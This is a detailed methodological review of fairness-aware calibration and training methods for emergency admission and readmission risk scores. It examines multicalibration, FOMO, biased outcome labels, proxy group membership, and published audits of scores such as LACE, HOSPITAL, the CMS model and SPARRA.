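The ECE of 0.089 for Black women is also puzzling. Each test half has about 13,700 of their visits, and in a group that large, a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE below 0.01 from chance alone. Overfitting is unlikely to be the cause, because the training half is just as large. A correction loop that ran until every bin was within 0.01 should have left a much smaller error. Perhaps the loop stopped early, or the study's ECE gives sparse bins more weight than usual. A hospital using the method should first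 check that the error on its training visits is below the tolerance.

### Small P values in very small groups

American Indian or Alaska Native men made 170 visits in total, so each test half has about 85. By chance, a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 0.11 if those visits were spread evenly over ten bins, or about 0.08 if they filled only five. The reported values of 0.119 and 0.097 are therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated the scores for these men were, before or after the change.

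The P value for the difference between the two corrections is below 0.001, although their intervals overlap almost completely. This is possible because the test compares the two methods on each of 100 splits. If intersectional correction has the lower error on 75 of them, the P value will be tiny, even if the difference is small and both errors vary widely from one split to the next.

As in the PMCBoost experiment, the small P value means that a lucky split is unlikely to explain the result, but it provides little evidence about new patients. Splitting the same visits 1,000 times would probably make the P value even smaller without adding any patients. The intervals have the same limitation because they describe variation between splits of these visits.

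The way Lett and colleagues split the data probably makes the results for small groups look better than they would be in use. According to the supplement, they balanced the training and test halves by outcome, gender and race. If they balanced combinations of these, each half had about 41 admissions among 85 American Indian or Alaska Native men. A correction that matched the group's admission rate in training would then also match it in testing. Among 85 new patients with the same underlying risk, the number of admissions could easily range from 32 to 50.

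### Changing the tolerance and the minimum group share

The supplement also reports results for α and γ each set to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. With α at 0.1, the models hardly changed. With γ at 0.1, only three adult intersections (White women, White men and Black women) were large enough to correct, and the differences between the treatments shrank. The choice between single attributes and intersections mattered most when both α and γ were low.

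Low settings of γ also make the algorithm correct more noise. The main setting, 0.001, only just includes American Indian or Alaska Native men, who account for 0.106% of visits. If their 85 training visits were spread evenly, each bin would hold eight or nine, and one more admission would raise a bin's observed rate by about 12 percentage points, far more than the one-point tolerance. In the supplement's tests with logistic regression, corrections at the lowest settings reached every group in the training data but carried over only partly to the test visits.

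The random forests also got worse on intersectional groups when γ was 0.1 and α was 0.01 or less. Lett and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Another possible cause is that corrections for large groups worsened the scores of smaller groups inside them, most of which get no correction of their own at this γ.

### FOMO: reducing the worst group's missed admissions

The study's second method, fairness-oriented multiobjective optimisation (FOMO), changes how a model is trained instead of correcting its scores afterwards. La Cava (2023) introduced it in *Optimizing fairness tradeoffs in machine learning with multiobjective meta-models* as a way to find several compromises between accuracy and fairness and then choose among them.

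FOMO works through the weights that most learning algorithms can attach to training records. In the simplest case, the algorithm minimises

w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_N m_N,

where m_i is 1 if the prediction for patient i is wrong and 0 if it is right. A higher weight for Asian men makes mistakes about them more costly, so the model tends to fit them better, perhaps at the expense of other groups. FOMO can calculate the weights from the protected attributes with a small formula instead of searching for each patient's weight separately. In one of La Cava's datasets, this reduced the number of values to search from 1,010 to 8, though it didn't significantly improve the models.

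According to Cava Lab's *API*, the software's documentation, the program trains a population of models with random weights, updates the weights with an evolutionary algorithm, and selects one model while saving the others. The search favours models that no other model beats on every goal. Suppose model A has an accuracy of 0.76 and misses 22% of admissions in its worst group, while model B has an accuracy of 0.75 and misses 17%. Both are reasonable compromises, but a model with an accuracy of 0.73 that misses 18% is not, because B is better on both measures.

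The hospital study aimed to minimise the highest false-negative rate (FNR) in any group and to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the share of admissions flagged and the share of discharges left unflagged. The second goal was needed because a model could reach an FNR of zero by flagging everyone. Lett and colleagues minimised the worst group's FNR rather than equalising FNRs across groups because a model can equalise them by getting worse for the groups it serves well.

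| | No correction | Marginal FOMO | Intersectional FOMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean group FNR, adults | 0.142 | 0.132 | 0.125 |
| Mean group FNR, Boston Children's Hospital | 0.108 | – | 0.102 |

The published FNRs are probably shares of admissions the model missed, which is what the software calculates from yes-or-no predictions. Given probabilities, it instead calculates a "soft" FNR, which is one minus the average score of the patients who needed admission. A soft FNR of 0.142 would mean an average score of 0.858 for those patients, which is implausibly high for a model with an AUROC of 0.85.

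The gains for individual groups were modest. Among White women, the FNR was 0.161 with marginal FOMO and 0.153 with intersectional FOMO, which would mean about 145 fewer misses over all 18,147 of their admissions in the data. At Boston Children's, the FNR for non-Hispanic American Indian or Alaska Native boys fell from 0.134 (95% interval 0 to 0.317) to 0.103 (0 to 0.293), with a P value of 0.02. This group had 19 visits and ten admissions, so each test half had about five admissions. The improvement amounts to one fewer missed admission in every six or seven splits, and all the splits draw on the same ten admissions.

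Small groups may also have distorted the search for weights. To save computing time, the team trained the adult FOMO models on 10% of the visits. That sample would contain about 17 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native men, eight of them ending in admission, so one missed patient would change the group's FNR by 12 percentage points. If this group often had the highest FNR, chance would have strongly influenced which models survived. La Cava originally scaled each group's deviation by the group's share of the data, partly so that the results would hold for new patients. Lett and colleagues tried a similar adjustment and saw no difference.

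FOMO's main drawback was lower precision, the share of flagged patients who go on to be admitted. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision over all cut-offs, and at Boston Children's it fell from 0.67 to 0.64 with intersectional FOMO. The loss was concentrated at very high cut-offs, where the model flags only the children it scores as most likely to be admitted. At cut-offs that caught more than half of the admissions, precision was nearly the same as without FOMO. The loss would therefore most affect a hospital that reserves beds only for near-certain admissions.

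(Multicalibration had a small cost there too. The paper reports no reduction in this measure for the calibrated models, but Lett and colleagues' supplement shows a fall from 0.67 to 0.65.)

False alarms may also have increased. The AUROC hardly changed, which suggests that the models separated admissions from discharges about as well as before. If so, part of the fall in FNR probably came from flagging more patients, including more who went home. A hospital could get the same effect by lowering the cut-off on its existing score, and a comparison with that simpler option would show how much FOMO adds.

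### Choosing between calibration and missed admissions

Calibration is the better target when staff use the score as a probability. If 40 patients are waiting and their scores add up to 12, a bed manager expects to need about 12 beds, and poor calibration would make that forecast unreliable. Lett and colleagues recommend fair calibration for departments with large racial inequalities in boarding times, because it keeps the score from moving a group up or down the queue without reason. They cite evidence that Black patients already board longer.

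The case for FNR is stronger when the score only triggers an alarm. In the supplement's illustrative timeline, the model makes its prediction within 20 minutes of triage, the doctor decides on admission after three and a half hours, and finding a room takes another two. A flagged patient could have a room ready when the doctor decides, while a patient just below the cut-off waits the full two hours, the same as one with a score near zero.

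A score can't satisfy both conditions when admission rates differ, so a hospital would want to know how much each method worsens results on the other method's target. The study reports each method's results only on its own target, so it doesn't show how much FOMO worsens calibration or how many admissions a multicalibrated model misses in each group. For future trials, Lett and colleagues want community stakeholders to help choose between the targets.

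For reserving beds, calibration seems the better starting point. A hospital can set any cut-off on a calibrated score, count the missed admissions in each group, and lower the cut-off if there are too many. A hospital that starts from a model chosen for its false negative rate would still have to check and perhaps correct the probabilities before a bed manager could add them up.

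## When the recorded outcome or group is distorted

Every calibration criterion compares scores with a recorded outcome. For an admission score, that outcome is a clinician's decision, which may differ from the patient's need for a bed. If clinicians admit one group less often than equally ill patients in another, a perfectly multicalibrated model will predict the lower rate for that group. Proportional multicalibration is stricter at low risk, so it reproduces the gap more exactly. This is probably the most serious objection to either criterion in emergency care. Pfohl (2020) argues more generally in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning for Clinical Risk Prediction* that fairness criteria based on observed data can't detect or correct bias from measurement error or a badly chosen outcome.

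### Equal need, unequal admission

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients who look alike at triage, and 200 in each group need a bed. Clinicians admit all 200 in group A but only 140 in group B, and nobody else. A model gives everyone a score of 0.20, which matches the true rate of need in both groups. The table shows what happens to group B's scores when the tolerance is 0.1.

| | Score | Error as a share of recorded admissions (0.14) | Error as a share of need (0.20) |
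|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.20 | 43% | 0% |
| MCBoost | 0.20 | 43% | 0% |
| PMCBoost | 0.14 | 0% | 30% |

The gap of 0.06 is below MCBoost's threshold of 0.1 but well above PMCBoost's 0.014. MCBoost leaves the correct score unchanged only because its tolerance happens to be large enough. With a tolerance of 0.05, it would have made the same correction as PMCBoost.

Testing on new visits wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same clinicians decided those admissions too. The hospital would see its PMC loss fall from 0.43 to zero and count that as an improvement. If doctors then relied on the lower scores, they might admit even fewer patients from group B, and the next model would learn from those decisions.

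The forecast of 0.14 for group B is still right for a bed manager who wants to know how many beds will fill tonight, but it misleads a doctor who reads it as a measure of how ill the patient is.

### Admission gaps in two Boston emergency departments

In the adult data that Lett and colleagues used, the admission rates were 14% for Black patients and 39% for White patients. This gap alone doesn't show bias. The White patients may have been older or sicker. People without a regular doctor may also bring minor complaints to the emergency department, which lowers their group's admission rate even if clinicians treat everyone alike.

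The size of the gap in admission rates between Black and White patients is uncertain. Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay*, kept 389,835 visits from the same database, and their counts give admission rates of 27% for Black patients and 42% for White patients. Lett and colleagues' smaller set has about half as many visits by Black patients but only a quarter as many admissions. For White patients, it has about two fifths as many visits and admissions. The cause of the difference is unclear. If the larger set is more representative of the hospital's visits, a model calibrated on the smaller one would predict about half the actual admission rate for Black patients, regardless of clinicians' biases.

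*Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (Coggan, Bischops and colleagues, 2025) used propensity-score matching to compare similar patients in 339,400 visits to a Boston children's hospital between 2019 and 2024. The method estimates how likely each patient was to be Black, given everything else in the record, and pairs each Black patient's visit with a White patient's visit that had nearly the same estimate. The table gives odds ratios relative to White patients, so a value below 1 means lower odds.

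| | Adults: urgent triage rating | Adults: admission | Children: admission, before adjustment | Children: admission, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Hispanic patients | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Asian patients | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

An odds ratio of 0.74 means that if 42% of White patients are admitted, the rate for comparable Black patients is about 35%.

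The adult result is the weaker of the two. The paper doesn't list age among its adjustment variables, although patients in their eighties had more than four times the odds of admission of those under 30. If the Black patients were younger on average, age could account for part of the gap. The team also couldn't adjust admissions for insurance or language, because the database had these only for visits that ended in admission.

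(That last detail also affects the PMCBoost experiment, which used insurance both as an input and to define groups. La Cava and colleagues may have filled in the field from a patient's other stays. An AUROC below 0.9 suggests that it didn't simply give away the outcome, but anyone repeating the experiment should check where the entries come from.)

The children's study adjusted for age, insurance, neighbourhood deprivation, earlier diagnoses, main complaint, vital signs and how crowded the department was. Most of the raw gap disappeared, so the raw gap was a poor measure of bias. A clear difference remained for Black and Hispanic children, but the study found matches for only about half of the Black children's visits and a third of the Hispanic children's, so the adjusted figures are weak evidence about the unmatched visits.

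The adjusted estimate of 0.77 could be too high or too low. The adjustment includes the triage nurse's urgency rating, and Black children had lower odds of getting the second most urgent rating (odds ratio 0.70). If nurses underrate Black children's urgency, the adjustment compares them with White children who are less ill, and the true disparity is larger than the estimate. But doctors also see things that aren't in the record, and if these differ between the groups, the true disparity could be smaller.

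A biased triage rating would do less damage if recorded admissions accurately reflected who needed admission. If triage underrated Black patients' urgency, they would then be admitted more often than White patients with the same rating, and multicalibration would correct the underestimate by raising their scores. In the children's data, however, Black children with the second most urgent rating had lower odds of admission than White children with that rating (odds ratio 0.86), so a correction based on these admissions would tend to lower their scores.

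### Which group's rate is the right one?

These odds ratios don't measure whether patients received the right care. Clinicians may send home Black patients who need a bed, or admit White patients who don't. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence for the first explanation. Across 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments, Black and Hispanic patients tended to get less urgent triage ratings than White patients, but physicians then evaluated them more intensively than White patients with the same main symptoms. We would expect this pattern if nurses had underrated the urgency of their conditions. The evidence is indirect because the study measured intensity by a billing unit for physicians' work, and more work doesn't always mean that a patient was sicker.

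The pattern also varies between hospitals. *Race, ethnicity, and language association with Undertriage in Pediatric emergency medicine* (Berkowitz, McCollum and Chamberlain, 2025) found 1.6 times the odds of undertriage when patients or caregivers preferred Spanish, which contrasts with earlier findings that Black patients face the highest risk. Language can also interact with race. Cava Lab's *What Drives Disparities in Emergency Admissions?* (2025) reports that White patients at the Boston children's hospital who used a Portuguese interpreter were less likely to be admitted than White English speakers, while Black patients who used one were more likely to be admitted than Black English speakers. A hospital therefore can't assume that a single correction factor for race from another hospital will suit its own records.

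The gaps seem to be largest among less ill patients. Coggan and colleagues found particularly large disparities among children with normal vital signs. Cava Lab lists a multicentre study by Romero Milà, Coggan and colleagues (2026) whose title reports the same pattern, *Ethnoracial disparities in emergency department triage are more pronounced in lower-risk visits*. The title of an earlier preprint describes the pattern as a "benefit of the doubt phenomenon", which suggests that nurses give some patients the benefit of the doubt more readily than others when the signs are ambiguous.

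Proportional multicalibration is strictest at low risk, which is a problem if clinicians' discretion makes recorded admissions least reliable there.

The children's study also trained a model on these records. The model gave more weight to a less urgent triage rating for Black and Hispanic children than for White children. Cava Lab concludes that such tools may learn and reproduce clinicians' biases. The model did learn different patterns for different groups, but the researchers would have to measure need separately to find out how far its scores understate it.

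### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

The best-known case of a distorted outcome had a separate measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme offering extra help with complex illnesses. The score predicted each patient's future healthcare costs. At the hospital studied, patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically.

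The score predicted cost about equally accurately for Black and White patients. But at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, so Black patients' predicted costs were lower too. If the programme had selected equally ill patients from both groups, Black patients would have made up 47% of those who qualified automatically, instead of 18%.

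Multicalibration by race would have changed very little here, because the scores already matched the recorded costs in both groups. Changing the outcome being predicted helped much more. The researchers worked with the manufacturer to try a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and it reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%.

Hospitals now also have a legal reason to look for such problems. Coggan and colleagues note in the adult study that a 2024 federal rule under the Affordable Care Act makes US health providers responsible for discrimination resulting from their use of AI-based decision support.

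Admission is a closer proxy for illness than cost is, since a doctor has at least examined the patient. But a hospital records a readmission only if the patient comes back. Suppose 20 of 100 discharged patients in each of two groups become seriously ill again. In one group 18 return, but in the other only 12 do, because the rest have no transport, fear the bill, go to another hospital or die at home. A calibrated score would give the second group an average risk of 0.12 instead of 0.20, and the patients who find it hardest to return would be less likely to get a nurse's call. Readmissions can also overstate illness in a group if patients without a family doctor return to hospital for problems that others have treated at a clinic.

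### Missing and unreliable group records

Multicalibration also depends on knowing who belongs to each group. In the counts from La Cava and colleagues' preprint, 79% of visits by patients of unknown race ended in admission. One possible explanation is that staff can't ask patients who arrive unconscious or in great distress, so "unknown" partly reflects how the visit went. If so, a model given that label would have information that might not exist yet at triage.

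The larger adult dataset doesn't support this explanation. There, 37% of visits by patients of unknown race ended in admission, close to the overall rate of 35%, so the 79% may come from how the smaller dataset was put together. MIMIC's documentation page *The edstays table* lists a race field in the table of emergency visits itself. A team that took race from inpatient records instead would have it only for patients who had been inpatients at some point, but it is unclear whether that happened here.

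Race was missing for 11% of visits in the children's study. A hospital can treat "unknown" as its own group and calibrate the scores for it, but the scores for Black and Hispanic children within that group could still be wrong in opposite directions. Even when race, ethnicity and gender are recorded, Lett and colleagues treat them as imperfect proxies for racism, sexism and barriers to care, which two patients with the same label may experience very differently.

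If the group is missing for everyone, a hospital can guess it from other data. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, work out what such guesses can guarantee. Let e be the share of all patients whom the proxy misclassifies, either by wrongly including them in the group or by wrongly leaving them out, and let MSE be the model's mean squared error. Then

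calibration error in the true group ≤ calibration error in the proxy group + the smaller of e and √(e × MSE).

The first limit, e, holds because each misclassified patient can add an error of at most 1. The second is tighter when the model predicts well, because its total error on the misclassified patients can't then be very large. Someone still has to measure e, which requires a separate dataset that contains both the true groups and the information the proxy uses.

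Bharti and colleagues tested the bound on two tasks with Californian census data and on 127,118 chest X-rays, where the proxies inferred race and sex from the images. For one X-ray model, the bound guaranteed only that the error was at most 0.42. Multicalibrating the model on the proxy groups lowered the bound to 0.13. Two other models began with an error of about 0.03 on the proxy groups, but their bounds for the true groups were 0.11 and 0.12. Further correction hardly lowered these bounds, because they came mostly from the proxies' mistakes.

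These numbers look better than they are for small groups, because Bharti and colleagues, like Ye and Li, average a group's error over all patients. A useless proxy that places nobody in the American Indian and Alaska Native group would misclassify only 0.27% of the visits in Lett and colleagues' data, so the bound would guarantee an error of at most 0.0027 for any model.

The guarantee limits error more tightly for larger groups, but still not tightly enough for a proportional criterion. Black patients account for 26% of those visits, so a guarantee of 0.05 allows an average error among them of 0.05/0.26, or 0.19, which is more than their recorded admission rate of 0.137.

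### What calibration can still correct

Multicalibration can still help when the recorded outcome is distorted, because it removes the error that the model adds. This brings the score closer to the true need when the model's error and the record's error point in the same direction. If the model in the first example had given group B a score of 0.08, correcting it to the recorded rate of 0.14 would halve its distance from the true need of 0.20. When the two errors point in opposite directions, they offset each other, and calibration removes that offset, as it did when the score started at 0.20.

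A hospital therefore needs evidence about patients' need that doesn't depend on the original decision to admit. Several sources could supply it, but each has a weakness.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return and admission within a few days of being sent home | Patients whom clinicians discharged too early | Misses people who can't return or who go elsewhere |
| Death or intensive care soon after the visit | Serious illness that clinicians underestimated | Too rare to judge small groups |
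| Treatment received after admission | Admissions that may have been unnecessary | Clinicians also decide who gets treatment |
| Independent review of charts with race removed | Whether other clinicians would have admitted the patient | Slow, and the notes may already be biased |

Coggan and colleagues also suggest standardised care pathways, which leave clinicians less discretion. These would improve both care and the records used to train future models.

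Chart review may be the most practical place to start, because a hospital can do it on a sample. In the first example, clinicians sent home 860 patients from group B, of whom 60 needed a bed. If reviewers checked the charts of a random 200 of the 860 and judged every case correctly, they would find about 14 such patients. The hospital could then estimate that between 170 and 230 of the group's 1,000 patients needed a bed. The range is wide, but all of it lies above the 140 whom clinicians admitted.

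## Readmission within 30 days: what existing scores show

No published study appears to have applied proportional multicalibration to readmission. La Cava and colleagues tested it on emergency admission, and Lett and colleagues used ordinary multicalibration for the same task. However, studies have examined how existing readmission scores perform in different groups, and we can use their results to assess how well those scores would satisfy proportional multicalibration. The assessment is often incomplete because most of these studies compared rankings or error rates between groups, and few compared predicted with observed risk.

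### LACE, HOSPITAL and the Medicare model

The LACE index, which the British Columbia trial used, and the HOSPITAL score are both points systems. HOSPITAL gives points for low haemoglobin or sodium at discharge, discharge from a cancer service, a procedure, an urgent admission, earlier admissions and a long stay. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, developed a larger regression model to compare hospitals' readmission rates. The model uses age and more than 100 other variables, mostly for medical conditions. In 2022, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* found no external validation of LACE or HOSPITAL that compared Black with White patients.

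Wang and colleagues made that comparison using 1.9 million discharges in Maryland and 8.7 million in Florida from 2016 to 2019. They had no blood results, so they dropped haemoglobin and sodium from the HOSPITAL score. They ran the CMS model with its published coefficients and again with coefficients retrained on half of the local data.

| | Observed readmissions | Flagged by LACE | Flagged by HOSPITAL | Average CMS prediction, unmodified | Average CMS prediction, retrained |
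|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, White | 11.13% | 12.92% | 11.62% | 10.27% | 14.14% |
| Maryland, Black | 12.77% | 18.62% | 14.12% | 10.82% | 15.84% |
| Maryland, low income | 12.73% | 17.60% | 14.29% | 10.67% | 15.46% |
| Maryland, other income | 10.59% | 12.88% | 10.84% | 10.37% | 14.30% |
| Florida, White | 13.94% | 14.81% | 14.07% | 10.11% | 15.97% |
| Florida, Black | 17.14% | 21.33% | 18.26% | 10.85% | 18.93% |
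| Florida, low income | 16.03% | 18.72% | 16.77% | 10.43% | 17.25% |
| Florida, other income | 13.60% | 14.62% | 13.66% | 10.19% | 16.17% |

Wang and colleagues treat the columns for all four models as predicted readmission rates and note that HOSPITAL's are closest to the observed rates. But the LACE and HOSPITAL columns give the percentage of patients above a cut-off. A lower cut-off would raise these percentages without changing any patient's estimated risk, so the close match isn't evidence that HOSPITAL is well calibrated.

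The paper's calibration measure has a similar problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a patient's score and the outcome (1 or 0). Every Brier score in the paper equals the share of wrong yes-or-no predictions for the same model and group, which suggests that the calculation used those predictions instead of the probabilities. For the unmodified CMS model in Maryland, both figures are 0.44. That is too high for a Brier score calculated from the probabilities, which here can't exceed the average score plus the readmission rate, or about 0.25, because a patient's squared error can't exceed the score plus the outcome. The reported finding that calibration was better for White patients is therefore a finding about error rates. The paper's Hosmer–Lemeshow P values, all below 0.001, are evidence of misfit, although the paper describes the fit as excellent. With millions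 of discharges, even trivial misfit would produce such values. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether calibration was equal across groups.

### Absolute and proportional error in the CMS model

The next table subtracts the unmodified CMS model's average prediction from the observed rate. All the predictions are too low.

| | Gap in percentage points | Gap as a share of the observed rate |
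|---|---|---|
| Maryland, White | 0.86 | 8% |
| Maryland, Black | 1.95 | 15% |
| Maryland, low income | 2.06 | 16% |
| Maryland, other income | 0.22 | 2% |
| Florida, White | 3.83 | 27% |
| Florida, Black | 6.29 | 37% |
| Florida, low income | 5.60 | 35% |
| Florida, other income | 3.41 | 25% |

With a tolerance of 0.1, every group would pass an absolute test, but Black and low-income patients in Maryland and all patients in Florida would fail a proportional one.

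This is only an illustration, because the two sets of figures cover different patients. The observed rates are for all discharges, while the CMS predictions are for the agency's "medicine cohort", which is 38% of discharges in Maryland and 30% in Florida.

The medicine cohort's missing readmission rates are probably close to the retrained model's overall average predictions, 14.7% in Maryland and 16.5% in Florida, because retraining a logistic regression normally makes its average prediction match the average outcome in the training data. If so, Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the retrained model overestimates risk in every group comes from comparing two different cohorts. The unmodified model would also be worse than the table suggests, with overall predictions 29% too low in Maryland and 38% too low in Florida.

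If we use the retrained model's predictions as rough estimates of each group's true readmission rate, the unmodified model's predictions in Maryland were 27% too low for White patients and 32% too low for Black patients. Most of the error is common to both groups. Multiplying every score by 1.40 would bring the average predictions to 14.4% for White patients and 15.2% for Black patients, within 2% and 4% of the estimated rates. A hospital that adopts a published model should therefore recalibrate it for all patients before looking for differences between groups. The racial gap may be larger than these estimates suggest, because the retrained model doesn't use race and its predictions could also be too low for Black patients.

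### The same flag, different readmission rates

For LACE and HOSPITAL, the observed readmission rates and the flags cover the same discharges. Wang and colleagues also report false-negative rates, so we can calculate how often patients on each side of the cut-off were readmitted. The share of flagged patients who were readmitted is the group's readmission rate times the proportion of readmissions that were flagged, divided by the share of patients flagged.

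| | White, flagged | Black, flagged | White, not flagged | Black, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 24% | 25% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| HOSPITAL, Maryland | 24% | 28% | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| LACE, Florida | 27% | 32% | 11.6% | 13.1% |
| HOSPITAL, Florida | 29% | 38% | 11.5% | 12.4% |

In every comparison, Black patients were readmitted more often than White patients with the same flag. The largest ratio, for patients flagged by the HOSPITAL score in Florida, is 1.34, which is more than the 80% rule would allow. This doesn't prove that the scores understate Black patients' risk, because flagged Black patients may have had more points on average than flagged White patients. To check, a hospital would need each group's readmission rate at each points total.

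The false-negative rates seem to show the opposite. In Maryland, LACE missed 72% of readmissions among White patients and 63% among Black patients, and the other models show the same pattern in both states. Wang and colleagues suggest that White patients may make more hospital visits when their risk is low, while Black patients may have less access to care. A simpler contributing cause is that when a group's average risk is higher, more of its members exceed any fixed cut-off, so even a perfectly calibrated score misses a smaller share of their readmissions and raises more false alarms.

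The racial gaps in error rates also varied between hospitals and generally shrank as the proportion of Black patients rose. In Maryland hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black, readmission rates were above average for patients of both races. A score calibrated by race across the state could therefore be too low for everyone at such a hospital. This study's version of the CMS model leaves out each hospital's own effect, which makes sense for comparing hospitals but not for predicting which patients will be readmitted.

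One study did test calibration within groups, for a simplified HOSPITAL score. *Assessing the impact of social determinants of health on predictive models* found poor calibration in all three groups it examined: patients aged 65 or older, Medicaid patients and obese patients. Adding individual social factors to the model improved calibration for the Medicaid patients. The evidence of poor calibration is again a Hosmer–Lemeshow P value, which doesn't measure how large the errors were.

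### Errors that cancel between risk levels

Predictions can be accurate on average for a group and still have large errors at particular scores. *Using the Elixhauser risk adjustment model to predict outcomes among patients hospitalized* gives an example from internal medicine patients at an Israeli hospital. The model, based on a standard list of accompanying illnesses, predicted 5,959 readmissions among 37,471 patients, and exactly 5,959 occurred. The study divided the patients into ten groups by predicted risk and judged the calibration good, but the prediction was 13% too low in the seventh group and 18% too high in the tenth. Both errors are more than four standard errors from zero, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

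These data also show how much the choice of bins matters. Eight of the ten groups, with 85% of the patients, have average predictions between 0.1 and 0.2. The next table sorts the groups by average prediction into equal-width bins and into geometric bins, each with an upper limit that is a fixed multiple of its lower limit.

| Bin | Patients | Predicted | Observed | Error as a share of the observed rate |
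|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal width** | | | | |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 31,913 | 14.3% | 14.5% | −1% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 5,558 | 25.1% | 24.0% | +5% |
| **Geometric** | | | | |
| 0.100 to 0.126 | 13,089 | 11.6% | 10.6% | +10% |
| 0.126 to 0.158 | 7,575 | 13.8% | 14.4% | −4% |
| 0.158 to 0.200 | 11,249 | 17.8% | 19.1% | −7% |
| 0.200 to 0.251 | 3,746 | 22.9% | 23.4% | −2% |
| 0.251 to 0.316 | 1,812 | 29.5% | 25.1% | +18% |

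The model would pass a proportional test at a tolerance of 0.05 with equal-width bins, but would fail even at 0.1 with geometric bins. The difference matters in practice because the Taiwanese hospital in Po and colleagues' study would change a patient's follow-up at a score of about 0.13, in the middle of the first equal-width bin. The table pools all patients, and the errors within a demographic group could be larger.

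### Fairness penalties at Stanford

Before the proportional criterion was proposed, Pfohl tested another approach to fairness on readmission models. The Stanford part of the study included 198,644 patients and used a neural network to predict readmission within 30 days. The next table shows the network's performance before any fairness adjustment. The standard errors are estimated from the size of the test set, a tenth of the patients.

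| | Readmission rate | AUROC | Average overprediction, in points | As a share of the rate | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 5.4% | 0.78 | 0.67 | 12% | 0.4 |
| Black | 5.8% | 0.66 | 0.74 | 13% | 0.8 |
| Hispanic | 5.4% | 0.77 | 0.21 | 4% | 0.4 |
| Other | 4.4% | 0.80 | 0.59 | 13% | 0.5 |
| White | 4.9% | 0.71 | 0.21 | 4% | 0.2 |

Pfohl describes the five calibration errors as small, and all are below one percentage point, but three exceed 10% of the readmission rate. The test set had only about 780 Black patients, of whom perhaps 45 were readmitted, and none of the five errors is as large as two standard errors. The evidence is therefore too weak to show whether the model passes a proportional test. The low AUROC for Black patients is a separate problem, which recalibration would hardly change.

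The experiment then trained the network to minimise its prediction error plus a penalty, equal to λ times a measure of how far the groups' scores differed, for ten values of λ between 0.001 and 10. Some penalties compared all patients' scores, which pushes the groups towards the same score distribution. Others compared only patients with the same outcome, which pushes the groups towards equal error rates.

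Across the study's databases and outcomes, the penalties for patients with the same outcome almost always worsened performance in every group as λ rose, and generally worsened calibration within groups. The penalties on all patients' scores had mixed effects, and one raised the readmission model's AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. Both kinds of penalty sometimes created new differences between groups in the readmission rate at a given score.

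Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem gave reason to expect some conflict, because the penalties targeted equal scores or equal error rates rather than calibration. The results are therefore a reason for caution about those targets, but they provide little evidence about post-processing methods such as PMCBoost.

### A 2026 audit without calibration by group

In *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, Adisa (2026) audited readmission models on 415,231 admissions from MIMIC-IV, the inpatient database of the same Boston hospital that supplied the adult emergency data. A readmission followed 18.0% of these admissions. Adisa trained the models on the earliest 70% of admissions and tested them on the latest 15%, which is closer to real use than a random split.

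The fairness check compared 16 groups, defined by race, age, gender or insurance, on AUROC, false-negative rate and the share of flagged patients who returned. AUROCs differed by at most 0.030 and false-negative rates by at most 0.034. Both gaps were within the limits Adisa had set (0.05 and 0.10), so the models were not corrected.

Adisa assessed calibration only for all patients together, so the audit can't establish whether a score of 0.15 corresponds to the same risk for Black and White patients. It did find that between 28% and 30% of flagged patients in every group returned. That is reassuring about patients above the cut-off of 0.2285 as a whole, but it doesn't show how risk varies among the majority below it. The audit also didn't cover any intersectional groups, such as Black women.

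The best model's Brier score of 0.146 is also weak evidence of good overall calibration, because giving every patient a predicted risk of 0.18 would achieve 0.148. The other two models scored 0.217 and 0.224, worse than that constant prediction, although one of them had the best AUROC. This is probably because Adisa gave readmissions extra weight in training, which inflates predicted risks. The same weighting probably inflated them in the Montreal admission model.

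### SPARRA and other scores that look a year ahead

A much larger audit, from Scotland, examined a risk score for a different outcome. SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates the risk of an emergency admission within a year for about 80% of the population. General practitioners use it to decide which patients might benefit from preventive care. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) evaluated its third version on 4.3 million people, counting deaths as well as emergency admissions.

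The score was generally well calibrated by sex, deprivation and place of residence. Its error rates varied widely between groups, which can happen even with a calibrated score when groups differ in risk.

The largest departures from calibration were by age and ethnicity. In the preprint's supplement, Thoma and colleagues report that the score may overestimate risk for people under 25 and seems to underestimate it for both White and non-White people. If the score is right overall but too low for both groups, it must be too high for the remaining 11%, whose ethnicity is missing. One possible explanation is that Public Health Scotland took ethnicity partly from hospital records, including some made after the prediction date. People admitted to hospital in the following year would then be more likely to have a recorded ethnicity, so both recorded groups would have more admissions than predicted.

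The check used ten equal-width bins. In the larger dataset for the next version of SPARRA, only 9% of the records were followed by an admission or death, so most people probably fall in the lowest bin. At a risk of 0.04, an error of one percentage point is a quarter of the risk, but it is almost invisible on a calibration plot that runs from 0 to 1.

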